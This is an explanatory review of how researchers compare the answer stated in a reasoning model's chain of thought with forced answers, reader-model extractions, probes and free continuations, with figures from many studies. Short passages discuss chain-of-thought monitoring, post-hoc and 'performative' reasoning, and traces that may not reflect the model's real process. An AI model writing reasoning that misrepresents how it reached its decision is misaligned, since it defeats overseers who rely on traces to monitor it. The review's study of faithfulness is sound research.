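# When the answer written in a reasoning trace differs from the answer extracted from it

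## Reasoning traces and the ways to read an answer before the end

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers a question. The answer that follows the trace is called the final output. In open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, special markers open and close the trace, and everything after the closing marker is the final output. Traces are long. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (Wang and Zhu, 2026) reports that on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the length for Qwen3-32B was 2,878 tokens (the word fragments these models read and write) with reasoning mode on and 698 with it off.

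A prefix is the part of a trace up to a chosen cut-off point. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) represents a trace as a series of steps a₁, a₂, …, a_T, and defines the state before step t as the question followed by steps a₁ to a_{t−1}. This state is the only input the model has when it writes step t. The same prefix can lead to different endings because the model normally draws each token from a probability distribution.

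Several techniques test what answer a model would give after any prefix of its reasoning trace. In the models measured, they do not always return the same answer.

### Why anyone wants the answer early

Researchers first wanted to read answers before the end of a trace so they could test the trace itself. If a model gives the same answer after two sentences of reasoning as after twenty, the last eighteen probably did not produce that answer, however sensible they look. Text that the model generates after its conclusion is settled is usually called post-hoc reasoning.

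Other researchers studied early answers to reduce the cost of generating tokens. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made Qwen3-4B answer after every sentence of its traces and found that the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model generated another 760 tokens on average. Stopping it there would save the cost of those tokens, but the risk is stopping too soon. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) has a category for early-stopped runs in which the model halts before reaching the right answer and gives a wrong one.

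Reasoning traces can also be used for monitoring. A person or a second model can check a trace for flawed logic or bad intentions while the first model is still working, but this helps only if the text reflects what the model has decided so far. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, acknowledges on its page about the honesty of reasoning traces that there is no specific reason why a trace must reflect the true process. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examines the same concern by comparing, at each step, an internal estimate of how far the model has committed to an answer with what the written trace has revealed.

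### Four readings and a comparison

The stated answer is the most recent answer to the whole question that is asserted in words in the trace. Partial results and options that are only being considered do not count. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition for an "answer proposal" in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" qualifies, but "Maybe the answer is X" does not, nor does a sentence that only announces a check of X.

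To get a forced answer, the experimenter cuts the trace off, closes it for the model, and usually supplies the opening words of an answer for the model to complete. The same model wrote the trace, so it can draw on its internal processing of the shortened trace as well as on the words.

A reader model is a second language model that sees only the text and reports which answer the text states, supports or will lead to. The prompt determines which of these three questions the reader answers. The prompt in *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) asks which of ten segments is the first to state the complete correct answer explicitly, and forbids the reader from solving the task itself. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model that wrote the trace had committed to one of four options, and let the reader return "N/A" so that it would have less reason to work out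 its own answer.

A trained head, which most papers call a probe, is a small predictor trained on the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally at each token. It outputs an answer or the probability that an answer is right. Boppana and colleagues trained their probe on prefixes of random length to predict which option the model would finally choose. A related tool, the logit lens, uses the model's own output matrix to turn the activations of a middle layer into word probabilities. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* uses it to track the probability of the correct answer from step to step.

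*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) calls searching for a stated answer passive and forcing an answer an active intervention. The distinction is useful because searching leaves the saved text unchanged, while forcing puts the model in a situation it did not reach by itself, so its answer may partly be an effect of the forcing.

For that reason, researchers often compare a forced answer with a free continuation, which is a new completion sampled from the same prefix with no instruction to stop reasoning. A free continuation shows one answer the prefix can lead to. It does not reveal an answer the model had already reached at the cut, because the model may write thousands more tokens before it finishes. Wang and Zhu sample eight continuations per prefix, and Du and colleagues sample fifty. If half of all possible continuations end in a given answer, the standard error of the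 measured share is about 18 percentage points with eight samples and 7 with fifty.

### The early-answering test of 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of forced answering that later work took up, under the name "early answering". Its three other tests inserted a mistake into the trace, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots.

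Their main model was a chat assistant with 175 billion parameters, not a reasoning model in today's sense. It reasoned because the prompt contained the phrase "Let's think step by step", and its traces averaged four sentences. The team collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, then cut each trace short at every sentence, starting with an empty version. After each shortened trace, they asked "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?" and checked whether the model made the same choice as it did after the full trace.

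The design used the same closing question to extract the answer after the full trace, so the two answers differed only in how much reasoning came before them. Current reasoning models end their own traces before the final output, whereas a forced answer comes after the experimenter ends the trace, so the comparison is less well controlled than it was in 2023.

For each task, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the model's answer matched its full-trace answer against the share of the trace it had seen, then measured the area over the curve. An area of zero would mean that every shortened trace, even the empty one, led to the same answer as the full trace. The area was 0.02 for ARC (Easy), a set of grade-school science questions, and 0.44 for AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. The trace changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time on the three tasks with the smallest areas, compared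 with more than 60% of the time on AQuA. The logic task LogiQA had the second-largest area, 0.26, although reasoning raised accuracy there by only about one point, so a trace can evidently change the answer without improving it. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion.

What a match shows is less clear. If a shortened trace gives the same answer, the model probably didn't need the rest of the trace to reach it. But the paper states that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that the researchers had no independent access to the model's real process. They offered the test as a way to rule out one kind of failure.

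### Silence and conflict

The drawing that opens the 2023 paper shows a wrong forced answer. The question is the value of 5!, which the full trace expands to 1×2×3×4×5 and then multiplies out to give a final answer of 120. When Lanham and colleagues cut the trace after the expansion and ask for the answer, they get 50. The shortened trace doesn't state an answer, so the 50 doesn't contradict one.

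An invented example shows the other possibility. A straight path is 60 metres long and has a lamp every 10 metres along both sides, with lamps at both ends. How many lamps are there? Each side has seven, which makes 14. Suppose the model's trace begins like this:

> The path is 60 metres and the lamps are 10 metres apart. 60 divided by 10 is 6. There are two sides, so the answer is 12. Let me check that against the question.

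If we cut the trace after the second sentence and force an answer, the model might give 14. The trace has not stated an answer at that point, since the 6 in the text is only a partial result. This is a silence case, in which another reading returns an answer when the trace has stated none. If we instead cut at the end of the passage, the forced answer might again be 14, but the trace now states 12. This is a conflict case, in which another reading returns a different answer from the one stated in the trace. If we let the model continue, it repeats its division and gives 12 as its final output.

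In a silence case, the text may simply not have stated the answer yet. In a conflict case such as this one, the text gives 12 and the forced answer is 14, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is correct. The final output here is also 12, which is wrong.

Most published gaps are silence cases, or at least include so many of them that they are hard to separate from conflicts. Boppana and colleagues find that a trained head predicts the final output earlier than a reader model can, but "N/A" was often a reasonable reply for the reader model to give. Across three open models and five benchmarks, Cheng and colleagues found that 84–89% of traces propose only one distinct answer, yet the average trace in that group proposes it five to nine times. Many traces therefore continue long after they first state an answer, which leaves plenty of text in which to look for conflicts.

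Adewuyi and colleagues come close to a direct count. They tested a clinical model on 434 short case descriptions, and in 94 of them it failed to give a usable diagnosis, mostly because its trace reached a limit of 3,000 tokens. Their software then closed the trace where necessary and requested a diagnosis, which this report calls a forced answer. In 19 of the 94 cases, a fixed set of rules found no stated diagnosis in the trace. The stated and forced diagnoses matched in 67 cases and differed in 8. A checkpoint from before the model's reinforcement learning failed in 93 cases, with no stated diagnosis in 18, matching diagnoses in 58 and different ones in 17.

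Conflicts were the smallest group for both checkpoints, but 17 in 93 is not rare. Some are slight, because the comparison is based on the wording of the diagnosis. In one case the forced answer only dropped a qualifier about blood clotting from "postpartum hemorrhage", but in another the diagnosis changed from juvenile idiopathic arthritis to osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. All of these runs had already failed once, so conflicts may well be less common in traces that finish normally.

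### What a reading can be right about

Papers score these readings against the model's final answer in the same run, the distribution of final answers over many continuations from the same prefix, or the correct answer to the question.

If we cut the lamp trace at the end of the quoted passage and sample 20 free continuations, eleven might give the answer 14 and the other nine the answer 12. A trained head might assign a probability of 55% to 14 and 45% to 12.

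| Reading at the cut | Final output of this run (12) | Spread over 20 continuations | Correct answer (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer: 12 | Right | Agrees with 9 of 20 | Wrong |
| Forced answer: 14 | Wrong | Agrees with 11 of 20 | Right |
| Trained head: 55% on 14, 45% on 12 | Wrong, if it has to name one answer | Exact | Right, if it has to name one answer |

The forced answer is the better choice here for someone who wants to stop early and keep a correct answer, while the stated answer is better for predicting what this run will output. The trained head describes the prefix better than either, but it still fails to predict what happened next because the outcome had close to even odds.

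Du and colleagues express two of these targets with one formula. Let r be 1 if a finished run meets some condition and 0 if it does not. The value of a prefix s is V(s) = E[r | s], the probability that a continuation from s meets the condition. The condition can be that the final answer is correct, or that it matches the original run's answer. In one of their geometry problems, about 52% of continuations from just before a self-checking step ended in the original run's answer. About 94% did when they started just after that step, in which the model found a sign error.

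Those figures also limit how often a reading can match a fresh run. If o(a) is the share of continuations from a prefix that end in answer a, a reading that names a will match a fresh run with probability o(a), so no reading of that prefix can match more often than the largest share. Before the self-check in the geometry problem, even the best possible reading would have been wrong about a fresh run nearly half the time. Resampling a text from many points along its length goes back at least to *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024). *Forking Fast* (2026) follows the whole distribution of final answers along a trace and finds that it stays stable for long stretches, then changes suddenly, sometimes after a single token.

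A forced answer can be correct and still be a poor predictor of the answer the model will reach if it keeps reasoning. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports an experiment on a small reasoning model using 24 prefixes at which the forced answer was always correct. Twelve prefixes came from traces that later ended in a wrong answer, and twelve came from traces of matched difficulty that ended in a correct one. Checking only whether the forced answers were correct would not have distinguished the two groups. When the model generated eight new continuations from each prefix, the forced answers were more accurate than the continuations by 50.0 percentage points in the first group and 2.1 in the second. Twelve prefixes is a small sample, and the 95% interval for the larger difference runs from 28.1 to 71.9 points.

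Wang and Zhu count a forced answer as a success when it is correct, while Boppana and colleagues, in their main comparison, count it when it matches the model's final answer, so percentages from the two papers aren't directly comparable. The two scores differ only on problems the model gets wrong, so the choice between them matters less when the model is nearly always right. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solves 96% of MATH-500 in Wang and Zhu's runs, so the scores can differ only slightly there.

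## Finding the stated answer: text matching and reader models

The stated answer in a trace isn't marked, so before comparing it with a forced answer, a researcher has to find the sentence that gives it, decide whether that sentence answers the whole question, and copy out the value. In the results, a mistake at any of these steps looks the same as a disagreement between the text and the model.

### What counts as stating an answer

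The correct answer to the lamp question from the previous section is 14, but the trace reaches 12 through a miscount. Several kinds of sentence in such a trace can contain a number.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Sets the stated answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial result | "60 divided by 10 is 6." | No |
| Option under consideration | "It could be 12, if each side has 6." | No |
| Tentative conclusion | "So the answer is 12?" | Studies differ |
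| Firm conclusion | "There are two sides, so the answer is 12." | Yes |
| Restatement | "As I found above, the answer is 12." | Yes, with the same value |

Cheng and colleagues don't count "Maybe the answer is X" as a stated answer, but *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) counts sentences such as "So the answer is 5?" Under this looser rule, the first stated answer comes earlier and traces contain more stated answers, so the same traces yield fewer silence cases and more chances for a conflict.

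In the silence case of the lamp example, a labeller who records the partial result 6 as the stated answer creates a false conflict with the forced answer of 14. Recording an option that appears in the trace only as a possibility has the same effect.

A missed correction is harder to notice. If the trace says "the answer is 12" and then "no, there are lamps at both ends, so 14", a label that stays at 12 produces a false conflict, because the text and the forced answer are both 14. Errors can also hide a real conflict. If the forced answer is 14 and the labeller overlooks a firm conclusion of 12, the conflict is counted among the silence cases.

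### Text matching

Text matching searches the trace for fixed patterns. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), an evaluation of small open models on mathematics, uses a typical procedure. The software first looks for the answer marker that the prompt told the model to use. If it finds none, it tries looser patterns, such as a boxed expression, a number or a concluding phrase. It then converts the match to a standard form and compares it with the correct answer. When a pattern matches more than once, researchers usually keep the last match in case the model corrected itself.

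Text matching works well on a final output because the prompt specifies the answer's format. The prompt rarely specifies the wording inside a trace, so the looser patterns have to find more of the answers there.

*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five matching rules on the responses of five open reasoning models. In one response from Qwen3-32B to a multiple-choice question, a strict search for phrases such as "answer is X" found nothing. A longer list of phrases picked up an answer from inside the trace. A rule that takes the last single capital letter returned "C", which was a unit of measurement in one of the options. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, Qwen3-32B scored 15.3% under the strict rule and 68.4% under the longer list. The strict rule counts a response as wrong if it finds no answer, so most of this difference probably reflects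 how the model phrases its answers.

Traces that list all the options are particularly difficult. Given "(B) fits, but (A), (C) and (D) are too large", a rule that takes the last option letter returns D, although the stated answer is B. Jo and colleagues describe a similar failure on questions that ask which statement is *not* correct, where a rule can extract a correct statement that the model discussed before answering. Numbers have the same problem. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), a study of mathematics tests in several languages, relaxed a stricter rule by taking the last number in the response, but in a trace that number may come from a line of arithmetic.

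Jo and colleagues come closest to reading a prefix when they search responses that reached the limit of 4,096 tokens before the model had finished reasoning. These made up 2.8–6.8% of responses, depending on the model. For three models the team used the list of answer phrases, which found no answer in 31%, 44% and 55% of the unfinished traces. For the other two they used rules that look for option letters, which found no answer in only 4% and 8%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the models differ as well as the rules, but option letters are bound to appear more often than phrases announcing an answer.

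Jo and colleagues treat an empty result as a failure because they are scoring accuracy. In a study of what a prefix states, an empty result is often correct, and the rule that always finds a letter is worse. How the software handles an empty result also matters. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* records "extraction failure" as a separate class, even though it counts those responses as incorrect. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, substitutes a random answer when the model gives none. That is reasonable for a benchmark score, but a random choice among ten options would differ from a forced answer nine times in ten, so it would turn most silence cases into false conflicts.

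### Three questions for a reader model

A reader model can handle wording that no list of patterns anticipates. Its answer depends on which of the three questions we put in the prompt. Suppose we cut the lamp trace after "so the answer is 12. Let me check that against the question." If we ask what the text states, the answer is 12. If we ask what the text supports, the model might accept the division and return 12, or work out that 10-metre gaps over 60 metres need seven lamps a side and return 14. If we ask for the final output, the model has to predict whether the check will find the error.

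A reader model can make mistakes even when asked only what the text states. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) asks a reader about one option at a time and instructs it to reply "yes" for each correct answer if the text mentions several, so the reader can return two stated answers for one text. A reader can also correct errors in what it copies. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026), a study of reports on heart scans, language models sometimes returned a corrected value where the report contained a typing error. A clinician might welcome that, but if a reader silently corrects 12 to 14, its output no longer shows that the trace stated 12.

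*Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) uses a second model to check whether a trace supports its answer. The second model condenses the trace into the steps that lead to that answer, and the researchers then check that these steps, together with the question, lead the second model to the correct answer. The second model can pass this check by solving the problem itself. Condensing also removes exploratory passages, which might have supported a different answer.

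A reader asked to predict the model's final answer can reasonably name one that the text has not stated. *APR* (2026), a method for training models to write shorter traces, instead gives its reader the final answer and has it look back for the first sentence in which the trace reaches that answer. If a trace states 12 and later 14, and ends on 14, the reader returns the sentence with 14, and the earlier 12 is not recorded. Kang and colleagues warn against this in one of their two prompts, where they tell the reader not to find candidates by matching the model's final answer.

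Jo and colleagues provide some evidence that reader models solve problems for themselves. In their method, answer regeneration, a model is given the question and the full earlier response, followed by "Answer:", and completes the text. The result is close to a forced answer if the same model wrote the response, while a different model acts as a reader. On MMLU responses from R1-Llama-8B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, the score was 68.8% when R1-Llama-8B did this second pass and 72.5% when Qwen3-8B did. The responses were the same, so the 3.7-point gain came from switching to Qwen3-8B.

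Qwen3-8B may simply copy answers more accurately. But 6.7% of R1-Llama-8B's responses were unfinished, so a reader model could have gained those points by working out missing answers. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can differ from one explicitly mentioned in the response.

Regeneration was still more faithful to the text than matching rules were. In 300 responses where the two disagreed, regeneration agreed with hand-labelled answers far more often. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, neither method was correct in most of the cases where they disagreed. Human reviewers judged regeneration correct in 16.3% of these cases and the rule in 6.1%.

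Matching rules and reader models also tend to fail differently. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026), which extracts facts from engineering documents, reports that its matching rules returned nothing when they failed, while its language models returned plausible but wrong values. Such values are harder to notice than missing ones, and they enter the data as stated answers.

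Hiding the question from the reader model would make it harder for the model to solve the problem, but it would also prevent the model from distinguishing a partial result from a full answer, since that depends on what the question asks. A better safeguard is to test the model on traces whose stated answer is wrong, because copying that answer and solving the problem then give different values.

### How often later answers differ from the first

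Kang and colleagues used a reader model, gpt-oss-120b, to find every candidate answer in a large set of traces. The reader receives the problem and the trace with numbered lines, identifies the quantity to be found, and lists each line that presents a candidate, together with the value. Under its prompt, it may not judge or re-derive the solution, but it may take a trivial last step. For example, if the problem is to find the remainder when N is divided by 1,000 and a line reads N = 123456, the reader records 456. Some candidates therefore come from lines one step short of stating the answer, so the first candidate can come slightly before the first stated answer.

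Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and found that 94.1% came from a line that presented a candidate and 94.0% had the right form. They checked only candidates the reader model had found, so the check does not show how many it missed. The distribution of first-candidate positions stayed much the same across two reader models with two prompts each. This suggests that the result does not depend on one prompt, although all four combinations could share the same errors.

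The study covered eight open models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and 3,427 traces from each. The mathematics problems came from AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (an American competition), AMC, Olympiad Bench and MATH-500. More than 90% of steps from one candidate answer to the next kept the same answer, whether right or wrong. Changes from a wrong answer to a right one usually made up less than 2% of steps.

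These percentages compare neighbouring candidates, not every later candidate with the first. A trace with five candidates has four such comparisons. If each pair had an independent 95% chance of matching, all five candidates would agree in only 81% of traces. Changes of answer probably cluster in a few difficult traces, so the true share may be higher. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that 84–89% of traces propose only one distinct answer.

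Kang and colleagues then compared the accuracy of the first candidate with that of the final output, averaging over the five problem sets. The last column is calculated from the average token counts in their appendix.

| Model | First candidate correct | Final output correct | Share of tokens after first candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B-RL | 78.8% | 81.2% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 15% |
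| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 62.3% | 65.1% | 17% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 79.8% | 81.4% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 21% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | 82.0% | 85.0% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 30% |

The main text of the paper gives a somewhat higher range for the token share, 16.8% to 47.8%, and an accuracy gain of 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. For Qwen3-8B, the gain was 7.6 points on Olympiad Bench but only 0.4 on AIME 2024.

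About 6% of the checked candidates were extracted incorrectly, which is larger than any of the average gains. If the reader model extracts a partial result as the first candidate, the first try is counted as wrong and the later text is credited with a correction it didn't make. If the model misses a wrong first candidate that the later text corrects, that correction isn't counted.

An early-stopping experiment supports the approximate size of the gain. The team trained a small detector to recognise candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. Accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% in the table, and the model generated 29.9% fewer tokens. A second small model then judged from the problem alone whether to wait for the third candidate instead. This raised accuracy to 81.8% but reduced the token saving to 24.5%.

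The text after the first candidate seems more useful for training. Models trained on traces cut at the sixth candidate scored 4.05 points higher than models trained on traces cut at the first. Better first candidates accounted for 3.75 of those points.

### Predicting the final output from the last stated answer

These results support the rule that the final output will be the last stated answer. While preparing their training data, Kang and colleagues also cut traces off at a candidate answer, closed them and let the original model write its final output. The output differed from the candidate in fewer than 0.5% of cases. This is a direct count of conflicts between a stated and a forced answer, but the traces were unusually favourable because all of them had originally ended in a correct answer and had presented that answer as a candidate more than six times.

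The rule can't return an answer before the first one appears in the trace. In the table above, between 59% and 85% of the tokens come before that point. A cut at a random token will therefore usually land where no answer has been stated, which helps explain why silence cases dominate the published gaps.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, go further and argue that the first solution in a trace is usually the best and that later ones often do harm. The title stands for "Forest of Errors", their term for the way one mistake in a trace branches into others. They compared the correctness of first and later solutions from five models on AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of the cases where at least one solution was wrong, 75.4–82.8% were wrong both times, 13.0–21.2% went from right to wrong, and 0.9–7.1% went from wrong to right.

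The paper presents the range of 75.4–82.8% as the chance that a wrong first solution stays wrong, but the denominator includes cases that began with a right solution. Counting only wrong first solutions, the same figures give 92–99%. The range of 13.0–21.2% overstates the risk of losing a right answer, because its denominator omits every case in which the right answer survived.

For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, Jiang and colleagues found nearly three times as many losses as corrections, while Kang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.8% after the first candidate. One possible reason for the difference is that Kang's team counted individual lines and Jiang's counted whole solutions. But another experiment by Jiang and colleagues also suggests that later solutions have a small net effect. When they stopped traces early to discard later solutions and changed nothing else, accuracy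 moved by no more than 0.2 points for any of seven models on any of five benchmarks. If later solutions did much net harm, accuracy should have risen. However, their method stops when repeated forced answers agree, so it doesn't cut exactly at the end of the first solution.

They also tested how reliably a correct solution leads to a correct final answer. They took solutions by Qwen3-8B that had reached the right answer, cut each one partway through, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut. When the cut fell in the first solution, 0.69% of continuations ended in a wrong answer. When it fell in the second, third or fourth, the averages were about 15%, 22% and 18%. The last stated answer may therefore be a weaker guide late in a trace that keeps trying new solutions. Part of the difference probably arises because the figures for later solutions include only problems on which the model wrote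 that many, and because an earlier solution could have been wrong.

### Error rates of extractors

Published checks often find extractors to be accurate, at least on complete responses. *xFinder* (2024) trained small models to extract answers and measured about 97% accuracy, while matching rules and GPT-4 did worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that matching rules were at least 98% accurate on 100 questionnaire responses per model. However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) dropped 17% of responses on average because its rules could not find the answer or the model's stated confidence. One cause was "implicit answers", where the content was correct but the response never stated the answer.

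*LogicSkills* (2026), a formal logic benchmark, estimates that its reader model is 98–99% accurate, based on a sample of 100 responses. GPT-4o screened the sample and flagged five responses, and a person then reviewed those five and ten of the others. The one clear error occurred when the tested model revised part of its answer midway through a response and the reader model extracted the old version. In a comparison with forced answers, this kind of error produces a false conflict.

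An error rate of 2% is small for scoring a benchmark but large for counting conflicts. Among 1,000 cut points at which the trace has stated an answer, the forced answer would truly differ at five if the rate were 0.5%, Kang and colleagues' upper figure. An extractor that is right 98% of the time would mislabel about 20 of the 1,000. If those wrong labels also differed from the forced answers, the study would report about 25 conflicts, of which 20 would be false.

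Extractor errors matter less where real conflicts are common. In Adewuyi and colleagues' failed clinical runs, a 2% error rate would add only one or two false conflicts to the 8 and 17 they counted. Where conflicts are rare, a researcher can read all 25 apparent ones and discard the false ones. Finding real conflicts that the extractor missed is harder, because the researcher also has to check a sample of the apparent agreements and silence cases.

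## Forced answers and free continuations from a cut-off trace

Forcing an answer avoids most extraction errors because the experimenter closes the trace and supplies opening text that fixes the answer's format. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues ask for the answer in a fixed data format and supply everything up to the opening quotation mark, so the next token should be an option letter. For numerical problems, they supply the LaTeX command that opens a box around the answer. When the model has to pick a software tool, they supply the start of a tool call up to the tool's name.

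Other studies force answers differently. Wang and Zhu's formula has no end-of-thinking marker. They add "Therefore, the final answer is" and an opening box directly to the trace, so the model answers while the format still indicates that it is reasoning. They decode greedily, taking the most probable token at each step, until the box closes or the model has written 64 tokens. Datta and colleagues record only the most probable option letter or number. Neither method leaves much room for further working, so the answer has to come from what the model computes while processing the prefix.

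### A series of answers from one trace

Forcing an answer after every sentence gives a series. For a trace with sentences R₁ to Rₙ, Datta and colleagues write the answers as A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ comes before any reasoning and Aₙ comes after the whole trace. The position of the last change is

t* = max { i : Aᵢ ≠ Aᵢ₊₁ },

and t* is −1 if the answer never changes.

The lamp trace has four sentences. Suppose its forced answers are 14, 10, 14, 14 and 14. The 10 appears after the sentence that mentions 10-metre gaps and disappears one sentence later, so the series has two changes and t* is 1. Datta and colleagues call a brief change like this a transient answer flip. They smooth each series by accepting a new answer only once it has held for several sentences in a row. Smoothing would make every answer in the lamp series 14.

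The lamp trace gives 12 as the answer from its third sentence on, so the last two forced answers are conflict cases. The series can't show this, because it compares forced answers only with one another.

The experiments covered Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The tasks were 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, 500 mathematics problems with single-token answers, 1,000 questions that required writing a search query, and 1,000 requests that required choosing one tool from a list. Two search queries counted as the same answer if a separate language model gave them very similar numerical representations. The results below are for Qwen3-4B, before and after smoothing.

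| Task | Traces with a change | Changes per trace | Share of tokens after the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 41.4% → 33.0% | 3.59 → 0.61 | 35.7% → 43.1% |
| Numerical answer | 80.6% → 76.5% | 7.15 → 1.64 | 42.6% → 51.8% |
| Search query | 46.5% → 37.0% | 0.85 → 0.41 | 64.7% → 44.7% |
| Tool choice | 2.3% → 1.2% | 0.21 → 0.02 | 41.3% → 56.6% |

The overall figure of 32% for this model combines tasks with very different rates. It seems to come from the smoothed series, because weighting the four tasks by sample size gives 31% after smoothing and 37% before. Before smoothing, the answer changed in 69–92% of traces on the numerical problems across all the models, but in only 1–13% on tool choice.

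The answer format accounts for some of this. With four options, a random guess has a one-in-four chance of matching the last answer. When Datta and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B before its first sentence of reasoning, accuracy fell by 14.6 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions and by 60.3 on the numerical problems.

Datta and colleagues write that the answer typically changes early in the trace, but by their token counts the last change comes nearer the middle. On the numerical problems, Qwen3-4B still had 43% of its tokens to write after the last change, or 52% with smoothing. These averages evidently leave out traces in which the answer never changed. Every token in those traces comes after the decision, so including those traces would push the tool-choice figure close to 100%.

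On harder tests the timing varied more. On problems from AIME 2026, 16% of the tokens came after the last change, or 33% after smoothing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, the figures were 50% and 67%. The model answered 5.2% of those questions correctly, so most of the answers it settled on were wrong. A stable series shows that further reasoning stopped changing the forced answer, which can happen whether or not the model has solved the problem.

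Flips are also common, with Qwen3-4B showing about two per multiple-choice trace and more than three per numerical trace. For these tasks, the team recorded the most probable answer instead of sampling one at random, so the flips come from the added sentences. A researcher who forces an answer at only one cut may therefore record a gap that would have disappeared a sentence later.

In an earlier paper, *Chain-of-Probe*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tracked a model's confidence from step to step. They call it "early answering" when a model already has an answer before it generates any reasoning. The reasoning appeared unnecessary in a significant number of their cases, depending on how few steps the task required. They also found many responses with a correct final answer but errors in the reasoning, and used the pattern of confidence to favour responses with sound reasoning. The reasoning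 may therefore contain errors even when the early and final answers are both correct.

### Comparing forcing with free continuation

Forced answers alone can't show whether forcing changes the result, so Wang and Zhu applied two procedures to the same prefixes. They used Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, each with thinking mode on and off, and GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort. They cut each trace at 10% intervals, from 10% to 90% of its length.

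Let p be the question, c the prefix and s the forcing words. The forced answer is

Forced(p, c) = greedy(p + c + s),

where the plus signs join pieces of text. For the free procedure, they sample eight continuations of p + c and calculate the share that end in the correct answer:

Free(p, c) = (1/8) × Σ 1[continuation i is correct].

Each term in the sum is 1 for a correct continuation and 0 for an incorrect one. With thinking mode on, Wang and Zhu count a problem as recoverable at a cut if the share of correct continuations is at least 0.75, or six of the eight.

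With thinking on and the trace cut off after 10%, 70% of MATH-500 problems were recoverable for Qwen3-32B, but the forced answer was correct for 34%. Forcing did worse than free continuation in every configuration. The free-continuation figures in the table appear to be average shares of correct continuations, which would explain why the first row has 75% and not 70%.

| Model | MATH-500, full trace | MATH-500, free at 10% | MATH-500, forced at 10% | GPQA-Diamond, free at 10% | GPQA-Diamond, forced at 10% |
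|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 82% | 75% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 91% | 76% | 29% | 65% | 40% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 76% | 70% | 25% | 64% | 26% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 90% | 74% | 21% | 60% | 34% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 92% | 22% | 82% | 19% |

GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so the forced answers from Qwen3-8B with thinking on and from GPT-OSS-120B were no better than random guesses.

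GPT-OSS-120B has the largest gap, and Wang and Zhu infer that the gap grows with a model's confidence. A simpler explanation is that the free score follows the model's ordinary accuracy, which is highest for GPT-OSS-120B. Its traces are also short, averaging 823 tokens, so a 10% prefix is only about 80 tokens long.

According to the abstract, forcing fails on 42% of the problems that free continuations solve, but that figure is 208 out of all 500 problems (41.6%). The correct denominator is the roughly 350 recoverable problems. If all 208 failures are among them, forcing failed on about 59%, a stronger result than the 42% in the abstract.

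The size of the gap also varies within the paper. Subtracting 34% from 70% gives 36 points, the table above gives 41, and the calculations for a mathematical bound use 54. By the last measure, the gap falls to 9 points when half the trace is available and to 5 points when 70% is.

### How much the forcing words matter

Wang and Zhu tried five sets of forcing words on 100 problems with three of the configurations. Every combination left a gap of at least 39 points, so no single choice of wording caused it. Forced accuracy still varied greatly with the wording, although they conclude that the test rules out format sensitivity. For Qwen3-32B with thinking on, it ranged from 41% with the best wording to 5% with a suffix that prompted for a bare number. That 36-point range is as large as the gap in the main result. GPT-OSS-120B ranged from 26% to 0%, while Qwen3-8B with thinking off varied less,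 from 29% to 16%.

Closing the thinking section probably wouldn't remove the gap. Datta and colleagues close it, and their model still loses most of its accuracy on numerical problems when they force it to answer before reasoning.

### The 208 failures and two worked problems

Wang and Zhu classify 59% of the 208 failures as random or premature output, in which the model wrote no more than two characters. In another 30% the model gave a recognisable partial result, and in about 11% it came close but made an error such as a wrong sign. None of the failures was a correct answer in an unexpected format, so strict grading didn't cause them.

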